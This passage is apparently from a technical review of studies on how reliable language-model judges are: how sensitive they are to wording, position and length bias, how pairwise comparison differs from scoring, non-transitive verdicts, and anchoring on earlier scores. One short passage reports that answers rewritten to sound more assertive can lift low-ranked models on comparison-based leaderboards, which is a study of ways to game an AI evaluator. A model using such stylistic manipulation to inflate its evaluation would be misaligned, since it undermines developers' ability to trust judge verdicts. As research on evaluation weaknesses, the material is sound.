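Coherence was the only task with more than two possible answers, which partly explains its large effect. Suppose a new wording lowers a judge's underlying score for a summary from 2.6 to 2.4. The rating drops from 3 to 2 on a five-point scale, but if the only options are "good" and "bad", the verdict is "bad" both times. Similarly, a YES doesn't show whether the judge's confidence was high or low.

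To estimate the effect of the rating scale, Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. This reduced the excess for coherence from 18.1 points to 7.4, only about 1.3 times the figure for factuality. A different cutoff would have given a different reduction, but the scale seems to account for most of the difference between coherence and the other tasks.

The small effects for relevance and preference could therefore mean that the judges are stable, or that having only two possible answers hides their instability. A developer who switches from ratings to yes-or-no answers will probably see fewer changed verdicts, but the judge may be just as sensitive to wording. Most of the changed coherence ratings moved by only one point. A one-point change hardly matters for an average over many summaries, but it can determine whether a particular summary passes.

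### When a rewording changes the question

These figures measure sensitivity to wording only if the two wordings mean the same thing. In the first version of JudgeSense, some pairs did not. One factuality instruction was to decide whether a response contained errors, while others were to decide whether it was correct. A judge that answered NO to the first and YES to the second was consistent, but JudgeSense counted its answers as contradictory. Nearly all the judges appeared to change their verdicts equally often, which suggested a fault in the test.

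Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version after review. It had other serious faults. The researchers had written its 75 items directly into the code but described them as taken from existing benchmarks. In comparisons, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose A would have got every one right. The new version draws on real collections, shows each pair in both orders and uses the same answer labels in the same direction for both wordings. But nobody has independently checked that people read each pair of instructions as the same question.

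*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-VL on judge prompts and four rewordings of each. Agreement across the five wordings averaged 0.40 on a form of kappa for several sets of verdicts, compared with 0.89 across repeated runs of the same prompt. Human annotators who worked from the same five wordings reached 0.80.

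However, people who compared the wordings rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so some may differ in meaning. One version asks whether a chatbot's response is understandable, and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A convoluted reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could consistently accept it under the first wording and reject it under the second. Differences like this probably explain some of the disagreement between wordings, but are unlikely to explain all of it, since the human annotators read the same instructions and agreed much more often.

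Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated the two kinds of change more carefully. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Some rewrites of the policy only changed the sentence structure, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that each of these kept the same rules, exceptions and threshold. Other rewrites were deliberately more lenient, for example by counting only clear and significant violations.

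The main judges were four small, cheap models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same wording was repeated. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

The judges in Weng and colleagues' study clearly follow the policy, but they also react somewhat to its phrasing. The smallest effect of a real change to the policy was more than three times the largest excess from a rewording, and a judge that could not tell the two apart would not move so consistently towards leniency. These results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges react with comparable strength to both kinds of change and cannot distinguish them.

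A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often when its instructions were reworded without changing their meaning than when they were repeated unchanged. Of the changes in its verdicts, 31% still involved equivalent rewrites and clear-cut cases, but the judge's ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain them.

### Similar totals, different verdicts

Leaderboards usually report only a total, which can stay the same while many verdicts change. Yorke (2026) tested this in *Behind Aggregate Scores* with 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, under eight sets of instructions. Each set used either the standard criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, asked for either reasoning before the verdict or a verdict label alone, and either included or omitted a sentence describing the task as coding assistance.

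The judge saw each pair in both orders and chose one of five verdicts each time, from much better to much worse. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win for one model or a tie. The total runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are evenly matched.

| Instructions | Change in total | Outcomes changed from standard | Outcomes changed on an unchanged repeat | Excess disagreement |
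|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 to 1.2 between runs | | 21.2% | |
| Standard, with coding description | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first, label only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |

Between the first two runs with the standard instructions, a fifth of the outcomes changed, but the total moved by only 1.2 points. The changes mostly cancelled out because 56 favoured GPT-4.1 mini and 49 favoured o3-mini. One step on the five-verdict scale is worth 25 points on a single prompt, so if all 105 outcomes had moved one step in the same direction, the total over 497 usable prompts would have changed by 105 × 25 / 497 = 5.3 points. With 56 steps one way and 49 the other, it would have changed by 7 × 25 / 497 = 0.35 points. The actual change was different because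 moves differ in size and a preference can get stronger or weaker without changing the winner.

The accuracy-first criteria also barely changed the total, but the share of outcomes they changed was 6.7 points higher than ordinary inconsistency explains. Some verdicts should change, since the judge had a different standard to apply. In one programming problem, GPT-4.1 mini's code failed all three of the examples supplied, while o3-mini's code passed them. The judge once gave the failing code a decisive win under the standard instructions, but favoured the working code under the accuracy-first criteria. It also reversed its verdict in a later repeat of the standard instructions, so the new criteria may not have caused the change.

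Asking for the label alone had a much larger effect, mostly by producing more ties. Ties rose from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5%, while only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Under the standard criteria, the label-only version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing the reasoning.

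The coding description fit about half the prompts, and the rest were mathematics problems. Its excess was 2.2 points on the coding prompts, too small to distinguish from zero, and 5.5 points on the mathematics problems. Adding accurate context may therefore have had no effect.

Verdicts changed mostly where the judge had only a weak preference. Yorke measured the strength of each preference in one standard run and counted changes in other runs. Repeating the standard instructions changed 43.4% of outcomes that had been exact ties and 33.8% of those half a step from a tie, but only about 5% of those with the two strongest levels of preference. Yagubyan found a similar pattern in a small test with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. A second prompt template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, mostly ones where the judge was already undecided.

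Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal published scores, so the benchmark contained many close calls. Verdicts would probably change less often for a pair with a clear winner.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

An accuracy figure can hide a change in the same way. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared short, medium and long prompts across ten judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss 120b, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B. In one task, each judge decided whether each of 600 answers to very difficult questions matched the known solution.

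Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, so accuracy alone would not reveal that the prompt changed the kind of errors the judge made. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were lenient, meaning that the judge accepted a wrong answer, compared with 52.4% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers. It would accept 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones with the short prompt, compared with 11 and 10 with the long prompt.

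Unlike the short prompt, the long one told the judge to check the reasoning and to reject a response for a single critical error, even if its final answer looked plausible. One would expect a judge that followed these instructions to give harsher verdicts. Which prompt is better depends on whether the developer cares about sound reasoning or only about the final answer.

Changing the level of detail in the prompt altered 2.5% of verdicts overall and 17.5% of those on the 47 most disputed answers. Much of the 2.5% may be ordinary inconsistency, because changing only the amount of reasoning the models did altered 2.0% of verdicts, but the researchers did not test this by repeating identical prompts. Switching to another judge model altered more verdicts, 4.1% overall and 36.5% on the disputed answers. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers based most of the correct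 labels on verdicts shared by at least 90% of the judge configurations.

### When the total moves too

Changes in individual verdicts do not always cancel out, so rewording a judge's prompt can also change its overall results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each response was harmful, using 12 different prompts. Depending on the prompt, it called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful.

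Some of these prompts differed in structure, for instance by having the judge assess each claim separately. But the share varied by up to 20.1 percentage points even between prompts that Zhang meant to differ only in surface wording. Zhang did not repeat any prompt unchanged, which would have shown how much the verdicts vary when the wording stays the same. However, such inconsistency would move verdicts in both directions and could hardly shift a total by 20 points.

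The type of verdict may explain why Zhang's totals moved so much more than Yorke's. A harsher standard applies to both answers in a comparison, so much of its effect cancels. But when a judge counts harmful responses, each additional response it labels harmful under a harsher wording adds to the total. Zhang's third version of each prompt produced higher rates than the other two in nearly every case, as one would expect if it made the judge stricter.

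Copyright requests accounted for most of the variation. Their harmful rate varied by up to 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. All the prompts defined harm as giving specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. That definition fits instructions for making a weapon better than it fits a paraphrase of a copyrighted text. It may have left unclear what counted as harm in copyright cases, so that small differences in wording could have a large effect. If so, clarifying the definition might help more than searching for the most neutral phrasing.

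The wording of the prompt can change which of two models has the higher harmful rate. In Zhang's results, GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine of the prompts and a lower one under two. The results do not show which prompt was right.

### Whether rigid scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. One conventional scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Under this method, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

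The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash read Gemma-2's written answers and decide whether they matched the correct ones. The standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same results. On a mathematics benchmark, conventional scoring was just as stable as the model judge because it accepted different ways of writing the same expression. The instability therefore came from rigid scoring, which using a model judge is one way to avoid.

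This finding is compatible with the others because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions to the models taking the test and did not change the judge's instructions. Their judge also had an easy task, comparing each response with a known answer rather than deciding how coherent a summary was or whether a paraphrase was harmful.

In their own data, too, individual verdicts changed while overall accuracy hardly varied. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC questions, and for 14% of those questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct.

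Rigid scoring could also inflate estimates of how sensitive judges are to wording. It can affect the estimates of Bellibatlu and colleagues because their method counts an answer without a readable label as a disagreement. They argue that it cannot, because their judges choose from a small, fixed set of labels. But on the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers 33% of the time under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. The researchers treat that result as a formatting problem, not as evidence about wording. On coherence, fewer than 1% of any judge's answers were unreadable, so rigid scoring cannot explain the effect there, which is the largest.

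### Combining wordings and reporting the differences

One way to reduce the effect of wording is to give the judge several versions of the instructions and combine its verdicts. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts matched human scores best when they kept only items on which at least three of the five wordings produced the same verdict, but this discards many of the difficult items. When they kept those items and gave them the average score, the match was worse on two of three datasets than when they averaged all the verdicts. They did not test whether repeating one wording five times worked as well.

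Yorke recommends that developers choose a few reasonable alternative sets of instructions before seeing any results, then run them alongside the main set and repeat each set unchanged. The report should list the alternatives and give, for each, the change in the total and the share of outcomes that changed, along with the same two figures for the unchanged repeats. Each set needs its own repeat because test-retest disagreement ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across Yorke's setups.

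For the accuracy-first criteria, such a report would include the 0.5-point fall in the total and the 26.9% of outcomes that changed, compared with 21.2% and 19.3% when Yorke repeated the two sets of instructions. Readers could use either set to compare the two models overall. If they used the individual verdicts as training labels, they would know that about a fifth of them could change on a repeat with either set.

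## Does a model judge decide differently when it compares, scores or sees the answers in another order?

Rewording a judge's instructions can accidentally change the question, which makes the results hard to interpret. Swapping the order of two answers avoids this problem because an answer's quality doesn't depend on its position.

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge each pair of answers in both orders. They can then report the flip rate, defined here as the share of pairs where swapping the answers changes the winner, or how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in either order for 80 of 100 pairs, and picks whichever answer comes first for the other 20. Swapping changes the winner in those 20 pairs, so the flip rate is 20%. Over both orders, the first position wins half the comparisons for the 80 pairs and all of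 them for the other 20. Its share of wins is therefore 60%, which gives a position bias of 0.10 above one half.

Repeating the 100 prompts in the same order would not reveal this bias. The judge would give the same verdicts again, so its test-retest reliability would be perfect.

### From 2023 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues documented position bias in 2023. Norman and colleagues cite other early studies in which swapping the order of the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

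In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, all at temperature 0. The results for six of them show how much judges now differ.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
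| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also the most biased. A developer who checked only whether its verdicts were repeatable would have chosen one of the worst judges in the study. (Without ties, position bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, as it does here for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two measures come from separate runs and probably treat ties differently, so they are best read separately.)

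The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, where the answers differ in correctness, often in ways that are hard to detect. A judge that cannot tell which answer is better has little except position to base its verdict on. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, but they matched about 96% of its labels, so few of its items were hard for them.

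Some verdicts would flip even without a swap, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts the changes expected by chance. Beyond chance, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two judges from 2024, but only 1 to 6 for five judges from 2026. Position bias is therefore much smaller in good recent judges, though small and cheap models can still have a lot of it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the flip rate was 32% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for several MiniMax models. Across the eight judges tested, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a judge that picks a different winner after a swap must be wrong in one of the two orders.

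A judge can also change many verdicts without favouring either position. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped, but the changes nearly balanced out. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that one judge kept only 48% of its verdicts on Swahili answers after a swap, although its overall position bias was acceptable. The paper concludes that the verdicts depended more on which answer came first than on which was better. However, a judge choosing at random would also keep about half its verdicts, so the cause could be noise. Repeating the prompts in the same order would help to distinguish noise from an effect of order.

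### What happens when the two orders disagree

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This stops an answer from winning because of its position, but it can also discard a real preference, as with Qwen's two-two splits. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when B comes first. Its written verdicts are A and then B, so the pair is recorded as a tie. But the average probability for A is 65%, so the judge leaned towards A overall.

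*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two ways of combining a judge's results from both answer orders, counting a tie as half correct. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, Llama-3.1-8B could answer "better", "worse" or "equal". Combining its written verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, and combining the probabilities before picking a winner raised this to 73.1%. For GPT-4o, a similar change added less than a point, presumably because its two verdicts disagreed less often.

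Declaring a winner from a 65% probability also has a drawback, because it makes a slight preference look like a firm one. Llama's squared error was lower when the researchers kept the average as a graded preference (0.222) than when they converted it to a winner (0.265). A developer who wants to know how certain a verdict is therefore needs the probability as well as the winner.

### Whether judges still prefer longer answers

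Early model judges also had a reputation for favouring longer answers. Norman and colleagues compared the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge they tested. They conclude that length is now a much smaller practical concern, at least when judges compare answers under one standard set of instructions.

That correlation describes ordinary answers, which differ in many ways besides length. Other researchers have padded an answer to see whether the verdict changes, and they still find an effect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding a harmless stock passage produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that extra length on the better answer changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges,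 and 4 and 7 for those from 2024. Since the longer answer was already the better one, many of these changes may come from judges penalising padding.

The effect of length also varies with the material. *BabelJudge* reports a susceptibility to length of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that judges of answers about images and text are more vulnerable to length than to order. The low correlations are reassuring for English text, but they don't show that padding an answer has no effect.

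### Comparing and scoring the same answers

Scoring answers one at a time avoids position bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also protects a judge from irrelevant differences in style. They had a model rewrite the losing answer in pairs from MT-Bench to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone. Then they had the pair judged again.

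When the judges compared answers directly, the rewritten answer became the winner about 35% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference changed only about 9% of the time. Results were similar for all four judges, which were open models from the Llama and Qwen families with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers calculated verdicts from the models' probabilities instead of sampling them, so random variation between runs should explain little of these changes.

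One possible explanation is that scores are too coarse to reflect a change of tone. Tripathi and colleagues also tested judges on pairs of answers that met every formatting requirement equally well, and the judges gave 85% to 93% of these pairs equal scores. In direct comparisons, they called only 2% to 7% of the pairs ties, although they were allowed to declare a tie and told to consider only the formatting. Equal scores were correct here, but a judge that gave every answer a 7 would also have produced them.

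A further test makes bluntness a less likely explanation, because the scores could still detect real faults. The researchers paired an answer that followed all the formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. Direct comparisons and scores both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed.

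Developers could exploit this weakness to move their models up a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, the models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and less in one based on scores.

Scoring is more accurate than comparing for some judges but not others. Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared the formats by averaging over each judge's probabilities, with and without a written explanation before the verdict. Taking the better result for each format, GPT-4o agreed with the RewardBench labels 90.5% of the time when picking the better answer and 88.0% when scoring each answer separately. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed 79.3% of the time when scoring each answer separately, 76.8% when scoring both in one prompt and 74.2% when picking the better answer. The researchers suggest that only a stronger model can make use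 of two answers at once.

Comparing answers draws attention to whatever differs between them, so style and position distort the verdict more easily than in scoring, especially when the answers are about equally good. Scoring is more likely to miss a small difference that matters. All the models in these two studies are now old, and the gap between the formats may be smaller for newer judges.

### Winners without a difference in score

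Yagubyan tested two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on pairs in which both answers were good. The experiment used 29 questions with closely matched answers. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, in random order, and scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of the comparisons on a question went against its majority verdict. (Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but it counts dissenting votes, whereas the flip rate used above compares one order with the other.) The disagreement was concentrated in about half of the questions, where it averaged 23.6%, compared with 2.9% in the rest. Because the order was random, some of the disagreement must come from position bias rather than pure inconsistency.

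The average scores of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the judges kept choosing a winner when they compared the two. Yagubyan concludes that forced comparisons can exaggerate differences that hardly exist. That may be true of a single vote, but we can't conclude from the scores that the answers were equally good. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. Chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 0.10, and the observed gaps were two to four times as large. Both answers also averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for the better one to score higher.

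In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, its scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its comparisons in 23% of pairs. They also counted a conflict when the two scores were equal but the comparison had a winner. Many of these ties show only that the scale was coarse, as with the crowd workers who scored and ranked answers. It is a more serious problem when the lower-scoring answer wins the comparison, and the 23% doesn't show how often that happened.

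### How many votes a verdict needs

Yagubyan used the same data to test how many repeated votes a stable verdict needs, by drawing smaller samples from the 50 votes and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about 3 votes on average, and reaching 95% took 11. On the half of the questions with the most disagreement, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%. The data cover two judges from one company and 29 deliberately close questions, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how many votes another developer would need.

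A verdict that matches the 50-vote majority can still be wrong. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right each time it is called, whatever the question. The majority of 11 independent votes is then right 92% of the time. But if the judge is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, the majority will be right 70% of the time however many votes are taken. Most judges are somewhere in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that majority voting did little to improve reliability because repeated votes tended to share the same errors.

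Voting therefore helps with random variation but does little to correct a stable bias. Lowering the temperature doesn't always remove random variation. Setting it to 0 reduced dissenting votes from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Comparisons can also contradict one another across three answers. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on more criteria, and three answers have these merits:

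| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge comparing three answers in pairs may find that A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and detail, and C beats A on clarity and detail. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but together they are *non-transitive*, so they give no ranking. If the judge instead gave each answer 3, 2 or 1 points for its place on each criterion and added them up, all three would get 6. Fixed scores can produce ties but never a cycle, because numbers have an order.

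Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive verdicts, in which a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. They used AlpacaEval, which ranks models by how often their answers beat those of one fixed baseline model. Across several groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate for three models of similar ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%, whichever models it judged. On another dataset, Tripathi and colleagues found rates of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B.

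Position bias partly explains the non-transitive verdicts. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo gave some non-transitive verdicts even when swapping the answers changed none of the winners, so position bias cannot be the only cause. Averaging over both orders, instead of using one random order, reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

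Ties can produce a milder form, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. *TrustJudge* attributes most of its non-transitive verdicts to ties, and its standard method records a tie whenever the two orders disagree. A correction for position bias can therefore create this inconsistency. The inconsistency need not be irrational. If three answers have true qualities of 6.8, 6.4 and 6.0, and a judge notices only differences above 0.5, it will call both neighbouring pairs equal but correctly prefer the best answer to the worst.

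*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how serious such contradictions are by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, the count is one.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

When verdicts are non-transitive, a model's leaderboard rank can depend on which baseline model it is compared with. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%. The two models are tied if GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo is ahead if Claude 3 Opus is.

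Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Yet when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, there was no case where model A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. The rankings changed because the margins of victory were uneven, as in the example above.

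Errors by the judge may not fully explain why models rank differently against different baselines. Models with different strengths can do so even if the judge is flawless. Suppose it ranks three models A, B, C on one question, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Its verdicts are transitive on each question, but over the three questions A beats B twice, B beats C twice and C beats A twice. Closely matched models would also change places by chance alone.

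A tournament in which every model meets every other avoids dependence on a single baseline. Xu and colleagues combined the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ and estimates the strengths from all the matches together:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The resulting ranking correlated 96.4% with a human leaderboard, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval, with both adjusted for length. The gain is small for so many extra comparisons. The researchers therefore also propose choosing opponents of similar strength, which performs almost as well and needs about 5 matches to place a new model among 20 others.

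### Finer scales and the probabilities behind a score

A longer scale does not always produce fewer equal scores, since a judge may still use only a few of the available numbers. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, equal scores on RewardBench fell from 35% of pairs to 24% with Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% with GPT-4o. Accuracy hardly changed for Llama and fell by 2.3 points for GPT-4o.

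Reading the judge's probabilities works better. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and the written score is normally the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 40% chance of a 5, 35% of a 4 and 25% of a 3, and another answer a 40% chance of a 5, 30% of a 3 and 30% of a 2. Both get a written score of 5, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.15 and 3.50.

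Wang, Zhang and Choi tested 120 cases, which included comparisons as well as scores. In 92 of them, the average of the judge's possible verdicts, weighted by probability, matched human preferences better than the most likely verdict. When GPT-4o scored answers on the 9-point scale without first explaining itself, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties. The written scores were equal in 17% of pairs, and each tie counts as half correct. The averages picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs, so the small differences in probability contained information about quality. This adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, to accuracy.

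*TrustJudge* uses a longer scale and averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This reduces conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23% to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of that improvement comes from how conflicts are counted. Two answers with equal scores count as a conflict if one wins the comparison, and averaged scores are rarely equal. Many developers cannot use the method. Norman and colleagues note that most of the companies whose models they tested do not reveal these probabilities. A developer can instead sample several scores and average them, which requires more calls to the model.

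### Prices and price differences

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistencies in language models similar to those of the gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

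In one kind of question, the model had to estimate the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, it saw two items with their prices and had to estimate how much one price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $260 for a room listed at $200 and up to $330 for a room listed at $250. The person would gain $60 from the $200 room and $80 from the $250 room, so the model should estimate that the price of the $250 room would have to rise by $20 to make the offers equal. If it estimates that this price would have to fall, the two kinds of question lead it to recommend different rooms.

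Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages for 48 pairs of offers. Depending on the model, the two methods gave reliably different values for 42% to 88% of the pairs. For 2% to 12.5% of pairs, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest reliable differences, but when the researchers tried to fit one set of values to all its answers, it also had the largest errors for hotels. So its low count probably reflects noisier answers rather than greater consistency.

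The models were more consistent when both estimates came from comparisons than when one came from prices and the other from comparisons. The researchers compared two offers directly and then through an intermediate offer, adding up the two price changes. The direct and indirect results favoured opposite offers in at most 4 of 96 tests for any model.

The parallel with the gamblers is not exact, because Ford and colleagues asked for a dollar amount in both questions and never for a simple choice. The models also had to guess, since a short description of someone's tastes gives little indication of what they would pay. The prices listed in the comparison may have guided those guesses, while the question about a single item gave no price. The researchers did not ask people the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models are more or less consistent than the people they stand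 in for.

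## Do earlier answers, requested reasons or objections change a model judge's verdict?

In most of the experiments so far, the judge started every verdict from a fresh prompt. Developers often save money by putting many items in one prompt. Some systems also show the judge an old score, ask it to explain itself or let someone dispute its decision. All of this text is part of how the verdict is elicited.

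### Several items in one prompt

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three judges 30 research proposals in a single prompt and had them accept or reject each in turn. They repeated this with 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency.

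Part of that gap would appear even if the judge ignored its earlier verdicts. Each proposal appears once per prompt, so after a good one the other 29 are slightly worse on average. This can account for at most 3.4 percentage points (1/29) of the 6.4-point gap. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that controls for each proposal's quality and how strict the judge was in each run. An acceptance still lowered the chance of another acceptance for all three judges.

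The effect is in the same direction as in the experiments where rating one advert pushed the next advert's rating away from the first. But those experiments compared rated adverts with unrated ones, while these judges always had both the previous proposal and their own verdict on it in the prompt. A strong proposal might make the next one look weak regardless of the verdict it received. A developer could separate the effect of the proposal from that of the verdict by changing an acceptance in the transcript to a rejection.

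Some developers deliberately include a graded example in the judge's prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes including a similar question with one scored answer, to make the judge's scoring more consistent. The judge sees the same example when scoring each of the four candidate answers to a question, so it shouldn't favour any of them, but a very good example could lower all four scores.

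### An old score for the same item

An earlier verdict on the same item tends to pull the new one towards it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from the failing range, so it carried no information about the text.

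Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they had this information. Their average drops ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The exact old score may matter less than being told of a failure. On one creative text, GPT-4.1's score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, though, each extra point in the old score raised the new one by about 0.27.

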